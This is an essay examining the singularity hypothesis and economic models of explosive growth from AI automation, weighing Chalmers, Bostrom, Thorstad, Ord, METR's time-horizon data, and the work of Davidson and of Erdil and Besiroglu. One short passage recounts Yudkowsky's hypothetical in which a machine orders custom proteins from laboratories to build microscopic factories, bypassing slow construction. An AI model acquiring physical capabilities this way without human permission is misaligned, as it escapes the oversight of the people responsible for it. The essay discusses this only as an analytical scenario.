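The term "singularity" predates the mechanism now associated with it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever-faster progress of technology and changes in ways of living, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam did not mention intelligent machines.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and called it "the last invention that man need ever make".

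Vinge introduced the word "singularity" for this kind of event in 1983 and made it better known with a 1993 essay, which predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea. By then the word had several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which technology changes so rapidly that nobody can foresee the consequences, from stricter ones, the strictest being that speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word for Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

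Kurzweil did not expect an infinity either. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of machines that improve machines, he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level already reached. That gives a Type I explosion, which never reaches infinity.

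### Intelligence and output need different evidence

Nordhaus's economic singularity has the same three parts, with output as the quantity that grows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against confusing a purely economic speed-up with an intelligence explosion. Its example is a model by Hanson in which people scan human brains and run the copies on computers. The world economy then doubles every few months, but no mind is smarter than the people alive today. Thorstad also sets aside the economic version, which he regards as a weaker claim that is highly contentious but deserves serious consideration.

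Economic output has a unit and a long but poor historical record, so the evidence for an economic singularity comes from that record and from models of how output feeds back into growth. For a singularity in intelligence, which has no agreed unit, the question is whether a gain in the ability to design machines produces a comparable gain in the next machine. Researchers look for evidence in the history of chip design, the performance of AI systems and the evolution of the brain.

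People can easily mistake evidence about one version for evidence about the other. Even if output growth accelerated for ten thousand years, human brains stayed much the same throughout. Yudkowsky observes that people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. We can therefore learn little from this record about what would happen if a mind could improve itself. For the same reason, the steady growth of income since the nineteenth century does not refute Good's claim.

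### Chalmers's argument from proportional gains

Chalmers argues that people will build machines at least as intelligent as an average human, that those machines will lead to others more intelligent than any human, and that these will lead to superintelligence. Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

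The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 generations later the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers.

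With one generation a year, this takes 49 years, and intelligence grows at a steady 10% a year. Chalmers's argument therefore leads to superintelligence without accelerating growth in the strict sense. Acceleration requires another idea, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If machines design computer chips, faster chips make the designers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

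The proportionality thesis could also fail, as Chalmers acknowledges. Suppose a 10% gain allows the next generation only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then raise intelligence by only about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a similar objection, pointing out that ever-smaller gains reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to his commentators, Chalmers answers that his definitions require each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. This resolves the logical problem but leaves open whether real machines would improve that much each generation.

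His evidence that they would is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability separated a man who designed a computer from people who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He also argues that it confuses design ability with intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

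Chalmers can avoid part of the second objection. His argument works for any ability that improves itself, such as programming, provided that progress in it carries over to abilities people care about. The argument also needs to hold only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. But he still needs evidence for those generations, and one example from the 1940s is not enough.

### Bostrom's equation

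The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the idea a quantitative form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion requires optimization power to stay high while recalcitrance stays low.

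Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while outside effort is constant. Since constant effort produces ever-larger gains, recalcitrance must halve each time capacity doubles. The system then becomes good enough to contribute to its own design. Thorstad reports that capacity would then double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18.

These figures follow if the system's own effort rises in proportion to its capacity and at first equals everyone else's combined. The time needed to reach I times the starting capacity is then

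18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)) months

As I grows, the fraction approaches 2 and its logarithm approaches 1, so the time approaches 18 months. The cases in the table have the same starting point and differ only in what happens to recalcitrance.

| Each time capacity doubles, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves (Bostrom's illustration) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
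| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Doubles | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The forecast depends almost entirely on recalcitrance, and the first doubling reveals little about which row is right.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance: the first computer emulation of a brain would be easy to improve, a system could absorb far more data, and its owners could run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason why they would continue long enough. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight could produce superintelligence, or that systems could improve quickly once they reason well enough in general. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without supporting it. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, also finds the case for low recalcitrance weak and concludes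 that the argument must depend on an enormous rise in effort.

Thorstad's most specific criticism is of the assumption of constant effort. Bostrom bases the 18-month doubling roughly on Moore's law and software progress, but chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to sustain Moore's law. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

For chips themselves, this conclusion depends on how one measures difficulty. Doubling chip density did become harder, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. Density doubled about twenty times, so the yearly gain in transistors rose about a millionfold while the effort rose only 18-fold. The effort needed to add each transistor fell by a factor of about 58,000. Bostrom's assumption requires a larger fall, by a factor of about a million, but the actual fall would still produce hyperbolic growth if a system's capacity and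 its design effort kept pace with chip density. Thorstad's case therefore relies on his other claim, that intelligence does not keep pace with chip density.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is rare, so the singularity hypothesis has a low initial probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. A commenter on the forum summary replies that long-run growth in output has been hyperbolic, so more such growth would be unremarkable. But that reading of history is disputed, and it concerns output rather than intelligence, so it does little to raise the initial probability of an intelligence explosion.

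His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Smarter researchers would face the same problem, since the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

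But growth can accelerate even when each doubling is harder than the last, as the same commenter points out, as long as research effort rises faster than difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes 12 months. With constant research effort, the next two take 18 and 27 months. If each doubling of capability also doubles the research effort that machines supply, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

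By this test, chips are a poor example for Thorstad, because each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder, so a modest rise in effort would be enough for acceleration. Research is estimated to get harder much faster in the US economy as a whole, which supports his argument better. We can't assume that AI resembles one case more than the other. Thorstad accepts that machines may have advantages as researchers and says that his point is about what a fixed amount of research produces. To show that growth must slow, he would also need to show that the amount of research will not rise fast enough.

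His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole computation runs at most ten times as fast. Better machines also require mines, chip factories and power stations, which take time to build.

Ord's analysis makes this objection more precise. He studies the generation time, which is how long a system takes to improve itself or build a successor. Intelligence can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total. The size of each generation's improvement hardly matters. If the generation time halves with every generation, adding one unit of ability each time is enough. As Li and colleagues found with fixed delays, no improvement is large enough if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

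Such a minimum seems likely. Some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, while training a better model takes months and developing new chip-making equipment can take decades. Ord expects growth to rise from its human-driven rate as machines shorten the loops, then settle at a much higher steady rate before levelling off. If each generation improved ability by 10% and the shortest loop took a month, ability would roughly triple every year. This would be accelerated growth rather than a singularity, but it could still be dangerously fast.

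Thorstad's fourth reason is the physical limits on computer hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits will end any explosion, but not necessarily near the human level. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limits of speed or intelligence. Even after individual chips stopped improving, building more of them could increase the number of machine researchers for as long as energy and materials allowed.

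The fifth reason is that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 to 114 billion, about 33-millionfold. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth.

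### What recent measurements show

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can now point to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (March 2026) corrected the figures for recent models downwards by up to 20%, which barely changes the trend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond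 16 hours.

Thorstad's statement that almost every measure shows at best linear gains is therefore out of date. His underlying claim, that intelligence rises less than proportionally with computing power, is harder to test. For example, if the computing power behind the best models doubled every four months and their time horizons doubled every five, horizons would grow exponentially over time but less than proportionally with computing power.

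Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the choice of scale, as Ord shows with chess. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds grow by 78% a year. Conversely, a time horizon that grows exponentially rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. There is no agreement on which scale measures intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's examples of chess and Go, though not necessarily the other three, which do not use Elo ratings.

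Ord compares time horizons to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a one-hour horizon means it completes an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. With a horizon of four hours, it succeeds 25% of the time, with 16 hours 71%, and with 64 hours 92%. The success rate rises quickly at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, mostly routine professional work on a computer. A model could achieve that and still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

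The trend also cannot show whether growth is accelerating towards a singularity. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019, so progress seems to have sped up. But Ord warns that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but ability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Nor does a longer time horizon by itself shorten the time needed to build the next model. So although time horizons are good evidence that AI systems have improved very fast, they are weak evidence about how fast the systems would improve themselves.

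### Three ways intelligence and growth can come apart

#### An intelligence explosion with little extra output

If Bostrom's illustrative 18-month timeline held, a system could become a thousand times more capable before anyone finished building a chip plant to use its designs. World output might grow 4% or 5% in that time, as it would have without the system. More generally, a machine can far surpass people at a task that does not limit production, as chess programs did decades ago with no visible effect on economic growth.

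In Yudkowsky's scenario for an explosion, the machine avoids the delay of slow construction. Once it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, receives custom proteins within days and uses them to build microscopic factories. To get from intelligence to production, a defender of the hypothesis has to add the assumptions that the machine can find a route like this, that the route is physically possible and that other people will let the machine take it.

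#### An output explosion with ordinary minds

In Hanson's brain-copying economy, the number of workers rises as fast as people can build computers. More output buys more computers, which restores the link from output to population. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year, far above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If the doubling time then stayed at three months, the growth rate would have jumped once, without an economic singularity in the strict sense or any gain in intelligence.

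Machine researchers can multiply in a similar way when programmers make the software more efficient, because the same computers can then run more copies. Ord notes that recent economic models of self-improving AI mostly describe this process. He calls it a labour explosion and treats it as a rough minimum for what could happen, since the machines could also work on becoming cleverer.

#### Both at once

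Extra output could pay for more computers and research, and smarter machines could raise output further. Yudkowsky describes a mild case, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, in which AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth rises smoothly to a higher rate. In his more extreme case, one system improves its own software or takes over more computers and quickly pulls ahead of the rest of the economy. The cases differ in whether a machine can improve itself faster than the world can build things for it.

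Every step between intelligence and growth needs a premise of its own.

| Step | Extra premise | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| From cleverer machines to better technology | The abilities that machines improve in themselves are the ones that hold back discovery | Machines excel at programming while medicine and energy advance as before |
| From better technology to more output | Factories, energy, permits and customers do not hold production back | Good designs wait years for use |
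| From more output to a rising growth rate | Output pays for research effort that rises faster than research gets harder | Growth jumps once, then levels off or falls |
| From more machines to cleverer machines | Extra research finds better minds as well as cheaper copies | Machine labour multiplies but nobody gets cleverer |

Chalmers's version of the argument includes a general form of the first premise, because he requires the self-improving ability to carry over to abilities people care about. Thorstad writes that, on leading theories of economic growth, rapid technological progress from AI leads to runaway growth in output. This claim holds in models where better technology raises production across the whole economy, so it assumes the second premise.

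Growth from building more machines does not need the first or the last of these premises. If machines can do what people do and factories can build them quickly, output can grow much faster even if machine intelligence stops at the human level. Thorstad's point that intelligence lags behind computing power does not affect this kind of growth, though bottlenecks and physical limits still do. Someone can therefore accept his whole case against the singularity hypothesis and still expect much faster economic growth, if machines can replace people in most kinds of work.

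## When machines that replace labour would make growth explode

Since the demographic transition, extra output has made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the feedback from output to ideas. Davidson asks what would happen if Google announced tomorrow that it had built robots able to do any job a person can, at lower cost. Firms could spend part of their income on more robots, so the workforce would again grow with output, even if people had no more children. More robots would produce more ideas, those ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for still more robots.

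Investing in ordinary machines does not make growth explode, because they need people to use them. If a charity gave everyone in the world a laptop, output would probably rise, but a second and third laptop each would add almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them. Machines that need no user don't have this limit. Davidson finds that most models economists built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once machines can replace people very easily. Trammell and Korinek also find, across the models they review, that automating all of production would be enough to greatly speed up growth, because machines could then build more machines.

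The harder cases are machines that can do most jobs but not all, or all jobs at a high price.

### How easily machines can replace people

Nordhaus reduces the economy to two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour grows slowly or not at all, while information capital improves every year and firms can buy more of it. Growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

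A standard formula shows how much this number matters. Let K be information capital, adjusted for quality, and L labour. With equal weights on the two, output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. The table keeps labour at one unit and adds capital. Each cell gives output and then the share of income that goes to capital if every input earns what it adds to production.

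| Units of capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 50% | 1; 50% | 1; 50% |
| 10 | 1.8; 9% | 3.2; 50% | 3.6; 61% |
| 1,000 | 2.0; 0.1% | 32; 50% | 96; 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0; almost 0% | 1,000; 50% | 42,000; 94% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never passes 2, however much capital firms add. The formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L), and only the labour term matters once K is very large. With an elasticity of 1.25, a million units of capital would produce about 31,000 units of output with no workers. So when the elasticity is above 1, enough capital can produce a lot without workers, even though the first few machines are poor replacements for them.

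If the elasticity is above 1 and capital keeps improving, capital's share of income tends to 100%. Output is then roughly proportional to the quality-adjusted stock of capital, and the growth rate rises without limit, as in the Type I explosion described earlier. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share tends to zero and growth falls towards the growth rate of labour, so income per person stops rising. At exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

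In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds 200% a year after about 70 years. Wages also rise faster and faster, because total income becomes enormous even as workers' share of it becomes tiny.

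Easy substitution is not enough without the improvement. In the table's last column, each extra unit of capital eventually adds only 1/32 of a unit of output a year. An economy that invested a quarter of its output would then add less than 1% a year to its capital, which would not replace the machines that wear out. Machines must be able to replace people, and they must also be cheap or productive enough for their output to fund a growing stock of machines.

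Nordhaus also considers substitution by consumers, who choose between information goods that get cheaper every year and handicrafts that don't. If they switch easily, consumption growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector but doesn't exceed it. If they don't, handicrafts take up more and more of their spending, and growth falls towards the handicraft rate. Only substitution in production can make growth rise without limit.

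US data put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour close to 1 but cannot show which side of 1 it is on. Nordhaus sees no reason for it to stay constant, and the prospect of machines with general intelligence is a reason to expect it to change. Earlier machines made workers more productive, whereas these could replace them. He notes that an airline doubles its pilots' productivity by cutting their number from two to one, but makes it infinite by cutting the number from one to zero. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if Simon was right about the machines, he was probably wrong about productivity.

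### Machines that do the research

In his two-input model, capital improves at a fixed 10% a year, however large the economy becomes. If machines also do the research, their rate of improvement can itself rise. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The exponent β is the earlier 1−φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps.

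Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software and machines do all the research on it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β, meaning that better software adds to research effort faster than it uses up the easy discoveries.

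Whether this holds depends on the field. The earlier estimate of β for computer chips was 0.2, and Davidson cites one equivalent to 0.15 for machine-learning software. If λ is 1, each doubling of the technology would multiply its growth rate by about 1.7 in chips and 1.8 in software. In the US economy, where the estimate of β is 3.1, each doubling would cut the growth rate by more than three-quarters. A λ below 1 would make acceleration less likely in every field, and λ probably is below 1 if machine researchers duplicate one another's work.

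Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same condition with a different model, in which people still make all the goods. Better technology raises output, which funds more machine researchers, so research effort again rises with technology. If λ is 1, growth accelerates when β is below 1 and slows when β is above 1. With the estimate of β for the whole US economy, growth could decline even if research were completely automated. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this obstacle search limits.

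Davidson accepts that this could happen but doesn't expect it. The switch to machine researchers would raise growth for a time, since research effort would jump. The fields that matter most for building more machine workers are those such as chips and software, where new ideas are becoming harder to find only slowly. The number of machine workers could therefore rise ever faster even if medical and farming research stayed difficult. He is most convinced by the reply that working out how to automate a task is itself a kind of research, so machines able to do all research could learn to do the factory work as well. That is plausible for office work, but automating physical jobs also takes experiments with real equipment.

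### When machines make the goods as well

In their review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describe three mechanisms that could make growth explosive: increasing returns, a fast-growing machine workforce, and a burst of automation within a few years. Like Davidson, they put the threshold at 30% a year, but they require output to exceed its previous peak by that much, so a rebound after a disaster does not count.

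Their argument from increasing returns covers machines that both do the research and produce the goods. Output is

Y = AK^κ

where K is the stock of machines of every kind, including machine workers. (They write β for the exponent κ and φ for the earlier β.) If κ is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. If κ is lower, something that people can't add to, such as land, is holding production back.

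Suppose output rises by 1%, and people invest the same share of it as before in machines and in research. The extra machines raise output by κ%. The extra research eventually raises technology, and so output, by λ/β%. If the two gains add up to more than the original 1%, each round of reinvestment returns more than went in, and growth accelerates. The condition is

λ/β + κ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' work to estimate that λ/β is about 0.32 for the US economy, which means growth accelerates if κ is above 0.68. The table applies this condition to four cases. The last column gives the factor by which the growth rate changes each time output doubles, assuming that λ = 1 and that the growth rates of technology and machines have settled into a constant ratio.

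| Who does the work | κ | λ/β + κ | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do the research and earn a third of income in production, roughly as capital does today | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Break-even case | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines do everything, but a fixed supply of land has a tenth of the weight | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| Machines do everything and nothing is in fixed supply | 1 | 1.32 | 1.18 |

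Today's economy resembles the first row, except that people do the research, and the table shows why feedback through machines and ideas has not produced acceleration. Acceleration would be gentle even in the last row, where B in the growth equation is about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's 0.55 for world history. On this path, growth would take more than 120 years to rise from 3% to 30% a year, or about 27 years if it started at 10%. Increasing returns would therefore make growth speed up, but whether it became explosive within decades would depend on how high automation pushed the rate at the start.

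### How fast a machine workforce could grow

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore also ask how fast the economy could grow if technology never improved. In their model, the economy can invest in ordinary capital and in AI systems that do the work of people. Both can increase together, so growth depends on how much output the economy saves and how much an AI worker costs.

They estimate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. They get this figure by dividing 10^15 operations a second, a rough estimate of the brain's computation, by the number of operations a second that a dollar of AI hardware provides. For growth to exceed 30% a year, the cost must be below $150,000 × S^(10/7), where S is the share of output that the economy invests.

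| Cost of a machine worker | Share of output the economy must invest for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

Western countries have often saved 20% of their output, and several East Asian countries have saved much more. Since the average American worker produces goods and services worth well over $100,000 a year, a machine that did the same work for $15,000 would pay for itself quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a delay of a few years between investing and getting the machines reduces growth only slightly.

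The estimate is sensitive to its weakest figure, the amount of computation the brain's work requires. No one knows that amount, and software may not match the brain. If a machine worker needed ten times as much hardware, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. On the other hand, the calculation holds hardware prices constant, although they have fallen for decades.

Growth in this model jumps to 30% and stays there. Erdil and Besiroglu report a similar result from Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence. At first, computers in that model do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, and growth stays at 4.3% a year. Once they do most jobs, growth rises to about 40%, close to the rate at which computers improve.

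A burst of automation could make growth explode even if no feedback followed. Suppose that machines taking over most jobs would make the economy ten times larger, as a one-time gain. Growth would average 4.7% a year if the change took fifty years, 12% if it took twenty, and 33% if it took eight. It would then fall back. In this case, explosive growth depends on how quickly firms adopt machines they already know how to build.

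### Loops that run between sectors

The condition λ/β + κ > 1 treats technology as a single thing, but advances in one field help others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output, which pays for more research, together outweigh diminishing returns.

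Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can produce growing gains when a network links them, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that making software 1% better eventually leads, through machine research, to a further 0.6% improvement in software. Without help from other fields, the next gain is 0.36%, and the gains keep fading. Suppose the same is true of chip design, and that a 1% gain in either field also brings a 0.5% gain in the other. If both improve by 1%, each improves by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1% in the next round and 1.21% in the round after, and the gains keep growing. In this example, each field must help the other. If software helps chip design but chips don't help software, the software gains still fade, and so do the gains they bring to chips.

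In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years when machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The 5% is striking because critics usually assume that explosive growth requires machines to do nearly everything. But the result depends on the calibration, especially on how fast AI improves at the start. By the formula given earlier, years left = 1/(B × current growth rate), a technology that already doubles every year needs a B of only 0.24 to reach a singularity in six years. A fast-growing field like AI therefore produces a short forecast more easily than the slow-growing world economy does.

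The loops through software, chip design and chip manufacture may not be equally strong. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a qualitative companion to this mathematical work, roughly estimates the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, the loop that needs the most construction.

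### Tasks that hold the others back

All these results become much weaker if machines can't do some essential task. Davidson gives the example of a firm that makes cheese sandwiches. If it automates making the bread and cheese but a person still puts the sandwiches together, the firm can't sell more sandwiches than that person can make.

The same thing happens across whole economies. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Farming was once a large part of every economy. As machines made food cheap, people spent only a little more on it, and farming shrank to a small part of output in rich countries. Further gains in farm productivity hardly affect total growth. This helps explain why more than a century of automation has not raised growth at the frontier.

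Aghion, Jones and Jones build a growth model on this effect, in which output requires many tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but cheaper machines lower it by making the automated tasks cost less. These two effects can cancel, so growth can stay steady and capital's share can stay well below 100% even as machines take over nearly every task. Charles Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argue that these tasks can keep the gains from broad automation small for a long time.

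Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then take over some of them and become so plentiful that the automated tasks cost almost nothing. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks. If output needs the tasks in fixed proportions and machines do nine-tenths of them, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task, so output can rise at most tenfold. Thorstad applied this rule to computation. If people can substitute a little between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5, the limit rises to a hundredfold. In general, with a share a of tasks automated and an elasticity σ below 1, output can reach at most 1/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

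| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if tasks are needed in fixed proportions | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none | none |

A ceiling on output limits growth only once the economy gets close to it, and most of these ceilings are far above today's output. Explosive growth could last for years before the tasks that machines cannot do slowed it down. Davidson imagines an economy in which machines can replace every worker except carers. While care is a small part of spending, everything else can grow extremely fast, but growth drops once most spending goes on care.

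The formula also gives the speed of automation needed for fast growth. If machines took over 3% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling would rise by about 3% a year with fixed proportions and 6% with an elasticity of 0.5. For 30% growth, machines would have to take over 23% of the remaining tasks each year in the first case and 12% in the second. A steady pace of automation therefore gives steady growth, and automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a temporary boost. For growth to keep rising, the share automated each year must increase, for example from half of the remaining tasks in one year to two-thirds in the next and three-quarters in the year after. The machines must also keep improving. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

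Critics and defenders therefore disagree mainly about how fast automation will go and whether it will stop. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers one model of what sets the speed, in which AI systems learn each task from data that people and machines produce by working. If the economy's stock of capital is fixed, automation can start quickly but always slows down, and people keep a long tail of tasks at which machines are not yet efficient enough to be worth using. If output can also be invested in more capital, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, data has steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. In that case, more output produces more data, which improves machines at the tasks they already do and makes them worth using for others.

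Unlike Nordhaus's condition, this one does not require the elasticity between capital and labour to be above 1 at any given moment. But Farboodi and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that, with enough data, a machine can do any task a person can. In their model, wages eventually stagnate where tasks are poor substitutes, whereas wages soar in Nordhaus's simulation. Two models can therefore both predict explosive growth but imply different outcomes for workers.

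#### Tasks that people want people to do

Some tasks, such as those of carers, athletes and priests, may stay with people because customers prefer a human to do them. Machines can already pour coffee, yet in 2023 a Starbucks barista in Washington earned about $17.50 an hour, while an average worker in India earned $2 to $3. Rich customers pay for a human barista, and wages elsewhere in the economy push up the price.

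Davidson doubts that such tastes alone would prevent explosive growth. If even one group of people didn't share them, its economy could grow explosively and would in time dominate the world economy. The model also implies that the share of spending that goes to automated goods would shrink towards zero. He thinks this unlikely, because those goods would include weapons and control of resources, and few governments would willingly stop competing for them.

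#### Law, materials and speed

Other obstacles would apply even if machines could do every job. Regulators might restrict AI, mines and power stations take time to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, inputs that people can't quickly add to, a preference for human-made goods, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend (alignment). They take regulation seriously, but note that it would have to be worldwide and lasting, even though any country that allowed the machines would gain a great deal. They criticise many of the other objections for lacking numbers. A shortage of land or energy would limit growth at some point, for example, but critics seldom show that it would keep growth below 30% a year. They conclude that the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth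 this century is about even, and warn against confidence in that figure.

Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30% a year, though he says he has spent very little time on the question. He notes that China grew by almost 10% a year for decades, that some firms grow by 30% a year under human management, and that bacteria grow far faster. These examples show that 30% growth is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about a whole economy at the technological frontier, which has no richer countries to copy and no larger market to expand into.

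### Whether the models assume their conclusion

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that explosive growth "follows trivially" from the assumptions of Davidson's and Erdil and Besiroglu's models. Once machines can replace all labour, output depends only on things that output can buy, so accumulation leads to more accumulation. The essay compares this to the joke about an economist stranded with tinned food who begins, "assume a can-opener".

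The charge is in one sense correct, because anyone who grants that machines can do every job cheaply and that returns to research stay as estimated has granted nearly everything the conclusion needs. The argument is still informative, because those premises could turn out to be false and the derivation shows which ones matter.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay also argues that the models balance on a knife edge, because a small change in the returns to machines would make growth die away or rise to infinity. When technology improves, growth accelerates for any κ above 0.68, which leaves a wide margin. The knife edge exists in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with constant technology, but it matters only in the very long run. Suppose doubling the machines raises output by 93% because land is scarce, and growth starts at 30% a year. When the economy is a hundred times larger, growth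 is still about 24%, if wear on the machines is small enough to ignore. If doubling the machines raises output by only 62%, growth has fallen to about 4% by then. Forecasts for this century can therefore ignore a small departure from constant returns, but not a large one.

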